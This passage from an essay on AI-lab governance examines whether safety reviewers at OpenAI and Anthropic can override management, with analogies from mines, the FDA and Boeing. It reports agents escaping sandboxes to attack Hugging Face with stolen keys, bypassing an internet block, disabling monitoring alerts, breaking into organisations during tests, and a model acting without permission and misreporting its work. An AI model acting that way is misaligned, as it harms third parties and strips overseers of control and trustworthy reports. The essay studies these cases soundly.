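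Politicians can also leave an uncaptured regulator idle. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and signalled that he did not want to slow down the industry. In such a climate, a regulator could receive every report and never impose a fine, which would bring p close to zero. An outside enforcer is therefore useful only if someone can make it act. Still, even a captured regulator has an advantage over a captured committee, because it holds no shares in the company and does not need the next funding round to close.

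### Would staff stop writing objections down?

The other main objection is that a duty to report overrides could make the records it relies on useless. The US Food and Drug Administration faced this problem in 1978. Some drug companies had allegedly replaced animals that fell ill during safety tests, so the agency required every testing laboratory to have a quality assurance unit that reported problems to management. Managers could then no longer claim they had not known. The companies argued that if government officials could read the units' reports, the reports would become bland public relations. The agency agreed not to ask for the findings during routine inspections and checked only that the units existed and worked properly.

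Braithwaite's rule is a compromise between that policy and full disclosure, because reports stay secret as long as management follows them. An inspector who expects the company to fix a fault can describe it bluntly without expecting outsiders to read the report. But the rule discourages candour most in the cases that matter most. If a release is worth $400 million and management clearly intends to go ahead, everyone knows that a written objection will go to the regulator. The inspector may be advised to raise a "question" over the phone instead of putting the objection in writing.

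The mine examiners offer some reassurance, since they kept writing down serious violations in a book that government inspectors read. But they had a personal motive, because they and their colleagues worked under the roof they were examining. An AI company's staff would mostly not suffer the harm that a dangerous model could do to a hospital or a bank.

Fear of dismissal makes this worse. CNBC reported that Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, while the company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared their phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. Whichever account is right, employees with that fear are unlikely to put an objection on a form that may reach a regulator.

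Braithwaite's remedy is to make it riskier for inspectors to stay silent than to speak up. Each quarter the compliance director would sign a declaration that the company had corrected every violation her group found or reported it to the government, and that management had acted on the group's disciplinary recommendations. Whenever the regulator discovered an offence by other means, it would compare these declarations with the group's files. Quarterly declarations would be too infrequent for an AI company, because an entire release can happen within three months. It would work better to require a signed statement before each model is released. Management would then need the inspector's signature, so it would no longer benefit from her silence.

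A director who risks prison for keeping quiet may report every trivial disagreement, and a small agency that receives a thousand reports will follow up few of them. She may also gain so much influence that management gives in on matters the rules never covered, which Braithwaite called "over-compliance". Fried and Reiter would recognise this danger, but here management can override her, report that it did so and let the regulator decide whether she was right.

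## OpenAI's record: objections overruled, reviews bypassed and releases held, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and the autumn of 2026, no regulator had powers over OpenAI close to those Braithwaite described. Outsiders rely on former employees, journalists and OpenAI's own posts to learn how the company treated its safety reviewers. Those sources are more likely to cover disputes that ended badly and delayed releases that the company wanted people to hear about. A reviewer who quietly won or lost an argument for a two-week delay in 2024 would probably not appear in them.

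### The safety board shared with Microsoft

In 2022 OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models for serious risks before their public release. That year Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. He said he had heard that the board, after learning of the test, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely. Microsoft first denied, then confirmed, that the test had used an OpenAI model.

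According to Hagey's *The Optimist*, OpenAI's outside directors learned of the skipped review from an employee who stopped one of them in a corridor after a board meeting. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, had bypassed the review. Complying would have delayed Microsoft by the time one review takes.

Hagey also describes two incidents involving the same board. Altman told the directors that it had approved three new features for GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. In 2023 Altman told Mira Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, did not need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice. If Hagey's account is right, this was an attempt to bypass the review by treating a new model as a variation on an old one, and it failed because Murati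 checked the claim.

Much of this came from people who wanted Altman gone, and WilmerHale's lawyers later concluded that the board had not removed him over product safety. But the claims are narrow and easy to check by seeing whether the approvals are on file.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a weaker case. Nobody has claimed that a reviewer objected to the product, which was built on a model much like ones OpenAI already sold to developers. Toner has said that the directors learned about the release on Twitter. They lost the chance to ask questions beforehand, though OpenAI could have told them in a single email.

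### GPT-4o and the team that ran short of computers

By the spring of 2024, OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework and a team to run its tests. The team tested GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, in about a week. In July, employees told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though a member of the preparedness team conceded that this had not been the best way to test the model.

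OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference, so a delay would have lost it the chance to go first. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that a later analysis had put the model above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning the model's ability to change people's minds. OpenAI's August system card had rated persuasion as a medium risk, which the company's framework allowed. The testers found the model acceptable in the time they had, and nobody overruled them. If the Journal's report is right, more time would have changed their answer.

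OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which researched how to control future AI systems. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the team had been struggling to get that computing power. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counts eight people known for their safety concerns who left around that time, two of whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed for leaking. The company then closed the team and moved its members to other research groups.

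Superalignment had no say over releases, so denying it resources was not strictly an override. It is still a warning about the protected budgets that Schuett and colleagues recommend, because OpenAI promised the 20% publicly and nobody outside management could make it keep that promise. Kokotajlo, who left in April, said he had given up shares in OpenAI to be free to criticise it. Most people who leave would find that expensive, which is one reason so few of these disputes reach the public.

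### The update that testers doubted

The best-documented case of OpenAI overruling an objection is a routine update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users, agree with their doubts and encourage them to act on impulse. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the results of automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it within days, after complaints.

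This account comes from OpenAI's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which said the decision to launch was wrong. OpenAI promised to block future launches based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics looked good.

OpenAI had little to lose by holding the update, since no funding round depended on it and the old version was working. Investor pressure therefore doesn't explain this override very well. Management relied on its figures rather than the testers' feeling about the update. Reviewers can be overruled even when little money is at stake if the company doesn't accept their kind of evidence.

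### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit security flaws, the agents escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hundreds of agents took part, using stolen passwords or keys and a previously unknown flaw to look for information that would help them complete their task. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already sold, and others on an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

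According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI by its own account learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. Those allegations await trial.

These agents were running inside OpenAI, so its review bodies had no release to assess. The Safety and Security Committee's power to delay covers model launches. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the attack. The models were therefore under weaker controls inside the company than in those products. In August OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the activities it thought riskiest and had not covered every training or test run in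 which a model could use tools.

### The Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, within weeks of the break-in. OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told Constantin that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its story.

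Both accounts describe senior staff who each handle one kind of risk, and nobody seems to have lost a job, but the accounts disagree about whether these people still form a team. This matters because a committee that wants to know the total risk of a release may now have to combine the assessments of three specialists or rely on the one executive above them. Constantin writes that the company called the change streamlining before a share listing, which would make it a small example of investor pressure affecting the reviewers without any investor asking for anything.

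If management meant to weaken the reviewers, it had little success. Two months later, Jain was the executive who explained why OpenAI was holding back its next model.

### Six holds in three months

OpenAI held back more of its own work between July and September 2026 than in all previous years on public record. It described the earlier holds in two posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*. In the table, RL stands for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

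| What OpenAI held | When | What had already happened | What the hold cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | From July, then restored case by case | The Hugging Face break-in | Research delays |
| RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | The break-in | Two weeks of training |
| The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The break-in, and worrying test results for Astra | Delay to later versions of Astra |
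| Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and its release | 7 August to 3 September | The break-in, in which Astra had no part | Unknown, as OpenAI had set no public date |
| Training, testing and tool use with the most capable models | From late September | An agent's escape on 20 September | Undisclosed |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October launch dropped, disclosed on 28 September | The same escape, by a different model | A new product |

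The first three holds are weak evidence of internal authority, because a company whose agents have just attacked another firm has good reason to stop and repair its test environment, whatever its safety committee thinks. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, and a member of its technical staff told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Management seems to have wanted these pauses, although OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring now takes about 20% of the computing power of the monitored models. Experts told Fortune (2026) in August that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company about to ask investors for $30 billion.

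The Astra delay is harder to classify. After running its own tests, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework then required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Internal inspection is supposed to work this way, with a test result triggering a written rule and the company holding back a model that has hurt nobody. But the finding came two and a half weeks after OpenAI had announced the break-in, while the Trump administration was working out how to evaluate new models before release, and OpenAI told the White House about the delay. No one can tell whether OpenAI would have followed the rule under less scrutiny.

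### How GPT-6 Astra got out

Four weeks later OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold. In one test the model chained attacks to break out of a protected web browser and run commands on the underlying computer. The company still judged its safeguards good enough for release, and restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

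Astra also behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test modelled on the break-in. OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and placed decoys around them to see whether they would cheat by attacking other systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack a supplier's software without permission. Both results may be right, because the tests measure different things. A committee told only about the first test would have thought the model safer than a committee told about both.

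A second doubt concerns how OpenAI monitors its agents, which it does partly by reading their chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can behave better in tests and still become harder to monitor through these notes. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, had worked on why the notes of Astra-class models had become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI launched Astra with chain-of-thought monitoring as one of its protections. No reviewer has said publicly that they asked the company to wait, so the record does not support calling this an override.

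Neither *Path to Astra* nor the August post mentions the Safety and Security Committee or the Safety Advisory Group, although the framework gave both bodies a part in such decisions. The committee may well have shaped the restrictions on Astra without the public knowing, since Kolter keeps its proceedings confidential. But both documents say "we" throughout, and the public evidence attributes the delay, the restrictions and the release only to the company as a whole, so the delay can't be counted as evidence of the committee's power.

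### A new member for the committee

Paul Christiano joined the committee six days after the release. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation confirmed that he would only be an observer on the company's board.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also took a seat on the company's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Three of the four committee members known at that point therefore also voted on the business their committee was checking. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance". It also promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's arrival in September 2026 appears to fulfil that promise a month early. If nobody else has left or joined, two of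 the committee's five members are now outside the company's board.

Christiano can read the raw test results himself, an ability the committee lacked and one that gives it more real authority on Aghion and Tirole's account. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He put the risk of a catastrophic and permanent loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he called these figures a way of stating his beliefs rather than the output of a model. A director with those beliefs has a strong reason to ask for a delay. But his appointment also weakens outside scrutiny, because he kept his job at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and must now stay out of all its model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

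### Fifteen minutes and two and a half hours

After the break-in, OpenAI adopted a rule that makes pausing the default. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The testers of April 2025, by contrast, had to persuade management to stop.

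The rule soon got something close to a test. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, got round the block and contacted a public chatbot. The alert came after 15 minutes. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI has not explained whether the alert was of the most serious kind, to which the 30-minute limit applies. If it was, staff missed the limit by a wide margin, even though they faced no investor pressure and only one training run was at stake.

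OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Beaumont reports that OpenAI had also just disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. As in July, the pause followed an incident.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence among these decisions that reviewers inside OpenAI can stop a product. The company had planned to release the model in October, but its safety staff found that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The September escape involved a different model, so no accident had yet discredited Astra.

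Complying meant losing an improvement that customers wanted. The model with these faults was also less likely to give up on difficult work, and OpenAI intended it for long tasks with little supervision. Jain described a choice between that persistence and the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Her team could also describe exactly what the model did wrong, unlike the people who thought the 2025 update felt slightly off.

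The case is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI had already stopped most work with its strongest models, and it announced the hold a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Launching a more stubborn and less truthful agent that week would have been reckless for the company as well as the public. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so the lost sales were probably modest. The person who announced the decision also works for Altman. Management accepted its safety staff's advice, and no case has come to light that would test the staff by having management refuse it.

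### Three dismissals

Within about a week of that announcement, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and published the letter on 8 October.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

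Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies doing. Korbak and colleagues write that he removed sensitive details before sharing material and that board members and senior executives knew about his work.

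An executive had given Wang access to their email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. All three deny being the source of a press report about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to follow.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that critical debate took place there daily. They also agreed with the researchers that the industry needs a commitment to keep models monitorable. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints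 the full note, which does not describe the breach.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three researchers. If they shared secrets with people who had no right to them, any company would have dismissed them, and it is a coincidence that they worked on safety. If they did what their jobs required under rules that the company was still writing, OpenAI removed three people who gave information to its internal and external overseers. None of the three had the power to hold a release, so the dismissals didn't override any decision, but they could still make future objections less likely.

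The committee could have read the investigators' file in confidence and told staff whether the reasons held up, without publishing any secrets. Instead, the research leaders answered publicly. They are part of the management whose decision the letter questioned, and their answer did not mention any review by the committee. Without such a review, staff have to choose between the leaders' account and the more detailed one from the people who lost their jobs.

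The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and in November the company signed an agreement that gives METR and three other evaluators deep access to its systems. Wang's wider fear was that employees would conclude that raising concerns could get them fired. This is difficult to check, because the evidence would be objections that employees never raised. OpenAI staff had spoken up before, and according to the letter, 394 of them signed a petition for the industry to slow down.

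### Monitors that agents can switch off

In early October, OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable the monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later, OpenAI published research in which more capable models proved harder to supervise. The 30-minute rule works only if the monitoring raises an alert, and any committee that relies on the same monitoring would have this weakness even if it were independent of investors.

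OpenAI disclosed both findings itself, as it had disclosed the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company determined to hide bad news from its overseers would not have published them, but California's attorney general was already asking questions, so staying silent was also risky.

Altman has promised that money will not decide the harder cases. He told Fortune that he would be happy to face the company and its investors and announce a decision "extremely against your financial interest right now", as Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports. Judging by what investors were willing to pay for OpenAI's shares in autumn 2026, none of the releases it held back that year came close to that description. The promise also covers only what Altman himself would do, which leaves open what happens when the committee wants a delay and he does not.

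## Anthropic's record: a rewritten pause rule and a trust that can be overruled

Anthropic tried to settle that question in advance with a written rule. In September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion, it published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. If its models grew more powerful faster than it could build the necessary safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy's history. As written, the rule applied regardless of whether management wanted the pause or what it would cost. Anthropic gave up that promise in February 2026, eight months before it filed to sell shares under a structure that gives its founders just over half the votes.

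### The pause rule

People in the field compared such policies to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One longtime critic of Anthropic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. But Ulysses's crew had orders to ignore him if he asked to be untied, whereas Anthropic's leaders could change their policy. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could argue against a change but not veto it.

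Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic rebuilt it around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its planned safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models. The company also dropped its unconditional promise to stop. Semafor (2026) reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

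In the six-week case, a rival will launch a comparable model in two weeks, so the company has hardly any lead. Under the new version, it could go ahead with its launch no matter how badly its safeguards had failed. With a three-month lead it might have to wait, but the people who know most about the lead are the managers who want to launch.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. One was that if it stopped alone, its rivals would carry on and the dangerous capability would arrive anyway, perhaps from a less careful company. Like Fried and Reiter's point about competition, this is a better argument against a pause over criminal misuse than against a pause over harm from the company's own systems.

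The other reason was that a strict rule put pressure on the staff who assess models. Suppose a score of 50 on a test of bioweapons knowledge triggers a pause that would cost $300 million, and a new model scores between 47 and 53 depending on how the testers prompt it. Their choice of method then determines whether the company pauses, and they know that their colleagues are waiting. Without the automatic pause, they can more easily report the whole range, which would help any committee that relies on their reports. But the pressure then falls on the executives and directors who read those reports, and they have more to gain from a launch than the testers do.

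Critics reply that a rule does not bind a company that can rewrite it, and the growth in Anthropic's value supports them. A pause that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost its owners $400 million in 2023 and $150 billion at the price of the 2026 share sale. A promise to pause is easy to make when little money is at stake, but it is useful only if the company still keeps it as the cost grows.

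In Anthropic's defence, nobody in 2023 could have written a sensible rule for the models of 2026, and the company explained its change, whereas xAI removed its thresholds without explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend written reasons as one protection, but Anthropic gave reasons and still dropped the rule. No reviewer has said publicly that they were asking for a pause at the time, so the rewrite may not have overridden any particular objection, but it removed a rule that a later reviewer could have relied on.

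Anthropic has since taken a similar position on slowing down in general. Mowshowitz concludes from its share prospectus that it will admit embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. He describes its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A long pause by Anthropic alone would fit badly with that plan.

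### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. On the cover of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes its governance structure as "novel" and divides its stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the board | None |
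| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

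Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express, so four people can decide any general vote. New stock cannot dilute the share. It lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If only three founders are left, two of them can direct half the vote.

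Lichtenberg also writes that if the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Seven founders all voting yes or no cannot tie, but after one departure they could split three against three. Public shareholders would then decide the matter, so a disagreement among the founders about safety could give outside investors the influence that the structure is supposed to deny them.

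In a copy of the filing seen by Reuters, Anthropic called its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned that its structure could lead to decisions against investors' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

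### Who can dismiss whom

The trust elects and removes its own directors, and the founders' share normally determines who fills the other seats. The board can dismiss the chief executive. The trustees elect their own successors, so an ordinary shareholder vote cannot replace them.

Large enough supermajorities of stockholders can, however, change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic described in 2023. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, because the stakes would be higher and the company would have less need to experiment.

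Anthropic did not publish the numbers in that announcement. Longterm Wiki, a reference site with automated fact checks, describes two routes from an older version of the company's charter. One involves 75% of the founders' voting stock, and the other requires 85% of the voting power. These figures are unconfirmed, and Anthropic has amended the charter since.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post published shortly before the prospectus, found no provision in the amended charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. The pseudonymous author inferred that the way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic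 later filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to the prospectus.

The founders' share of the vote probably matters more than the exact percentage needed to end the trust. If ending it takes 85% of the general vote and the Class F share counts towards that total, the founders start with 50.1 points and need 34.9 of the other 49.9, or 70% of the Class A votes. If the threshold were 75%, they would need about half. Even if all the outside investors agreed, they could not reach either threshold without the founders. The "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter described as a power of investors would then work only with the founders' consent.

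If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the founders may not need investors' votes to do it. Anthropic's staff would also have a vote, whereas OpenAI's staff in November 2023 could only threaten to leave. But they would be voting alongside the executives they work for, and many own shares that a long delay could make less valuable.

But giving employees a vote could also restrain the founders, who could not overrule the trust without employee support. Staff who joined Anthropic because of its safety promises might refuse to give it. Rijo reports that holders of Class E stock lose it if they go to work for a rival, so the outcome depends a lot on which employees stay.

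### Protection from whom?

The structure protects the founders well against outside shareholders. A hostile bidder could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose every general vote. The structure protects them less against companies that supply Anthropic with money and computing power. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, but Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version of the contract. A safety hold that pushed revenue below a target could cost the company funding it was counting on, without a shareholder vote.

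It is harder to tell whether a safety body has power over the founders. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both got their seats from the trust, although loops inferred this for Liddell by elimination. Suppose they ask for the six-week delay, Dario Amodei refuses, and the question goes to the full board.

In early October 2026 the board had six members and an empty seat. The trust had elected Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors holding preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. If the directors split along these lines, the vote would be three to three. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so the model would ship on Friday. With a fourth director from the trust, the delay could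 win four to three.

According to the prospectus, the trust's directors will make up a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. That count includes vacant seats, so they may not be a majority of the directors in office. Amodei would lose his casting vote if he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal, but a vote on a release date looks like ordinary business, in which he would keep it.

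The trust may also be unable to fill the seventh seat on its own. The news aggregator HeadTopics reported that its nominee needs the consent of a board committee. According to Reuters, the prospectus lists Daniela Amodei as a member of the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board. The trust's formal control therefore allows a founder to help choose directors.

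Directors can vote against the wishes of those who elected them. Hastings might side with Amodei, and Razavi might want the delay. Directors elected by the trust also owe duties to stockholders. The example shows only how much depends on an empty seat that the trust could fill.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to the decision than any director, but the post has belonged to founders. Jared Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish in the role in 2024, and both are among the seven who direct the Class F share. A founder may well insist on a delay, and may find it easier than an employee would because he is hard to dismiss. But he would not be an independent check on the other six.

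The trust should gain power as the founders leave. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would keep its board majority after the Class F share lapsed. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would be slow to replace the ones they elect. Reuters reports that even if the Class T stock passed to someone who did not share the mission, the rules would require directors to follow the company's public benefit purpose. These provisions do little to help a safety committee in a dispute with the current founders.

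### How the trust has used its powers

The trust was slow to fill its board seats. Its predecessor, a committee that Anthropic wrote into its investment documents in 2021, was due to elect a first director in 2023. Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, joined the board in 2024. Anthropic had promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) records Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026, which gave the trust a fourth director about a year before that deadline.

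The trust's directors lost their majority in May when Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, loops writes. The trust had not replaced him by early October, so its directors were at most half of the board for most of 2026. The board rewrote the pause rule in February, before Narasimhan arrived, so the trust's directors could not have blocked the change on their own even if all of them had opposed it.

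Only one of the five original trustees, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, remained in October 2026. Lichtenberg lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty.

The current trustees are experienced and independent, and none needs Anthropic's money. But none built a career in AI safety research, as their predecessor Paul Christiano had. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Aghion and Tirole's account of real authority implies that trustees who cannot judge a test result themselves depend on whoever explains it to them.

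The trustees do have a right to some information. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. *The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, says the trust can also request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. If that is correct, it may be the trust's most useful power in a dispute about a model, because the trustees could get an opinion that management had not prepared.

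The trust's formal role does not extend to release decisions. Popular AI reports that, under Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. In 2023 the company said it expected the trust to focus on extreme events and long-term issues, for example by making sure that leaders had reason to evaluate models carefully instead of racing to market first. Nobody has reported the trust stopping or delaying a release. It may have had no reason to, or the directors it chose may have settled matters privately. Its visible acts are appointments, and it took months to fill one seat, which suggests that it does not expect to need every vote.

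### What Anthropic stopped in 2026

The company did stop some of its own work that summer. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests dating back to April. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

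Halting the evaluations is the easier decision to explain. Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems during tests, and continuing without checking the test setup would have risked lawsuits and further break-ins. Management had good reason to stop the tests even without a request from a safety body. The halt also cost little in sales, because customers kept the models they already had.

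The pause in training environments was a bigger sacrifice, since models learn useful skills there and rivals were still training theirs. It is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will accept some delay without a promise from its competitors. The danger came from what Anthropic's own systems might do, and the argument that rivals will carry on is weakest for that kind of danger. However, the pause lasted only weeks and came after real break-ins.

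Anthropic announced both steps as company decisions. The trustees could not have ordered either one directly, because they have no authority over daily management. The Responsible Scaling Officer or the board's safety committee could have asked for either step, but a request would have met little resistance after the break-ins. Neither step delayed a finished product that customers were waiting for, so neither tested whether the officer could refuse to approve a launch that Amodei wanted.

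## Aviation and spaceflight: safety staff who work for the organisation they check

No safety officer at an AI company is known to have refused a launch that the chief executive wanted. In aviation and spaceflight, staff have raised such objections for decades, and investigators have published what happened to some of them, usually in reports on fatal accidents.

### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

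In the United States, a new airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before its maker can sell it. The agency has too few engineers to check every part of a modern aircraft, so it relies on delegated inspection, authorising some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. The government writes the rules, unlike in enforced self-regulation, and the company's staff decide whether a design complies.

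*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing employees check the company's work for the FAA. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act on its behalf, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that let it authorise whole companies. Boeing now appoints and pays about 1,500 representatives, and Boeing managers supervise them. The FAA can withdraw a representative's status for poor work, but it seldom does, and one such removal took more than three years. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives once knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check had gone.

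The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 Boeing employees acting as FAA representatives. Boeing's procedures put advisers between the engineers and the representatives and limited direct contact to technical questions. On the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA could still formally refuse a certificate, but in practice authority lay with the people who knew the aircraft's design.

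### What the FAA did not hear about the 737 MAX

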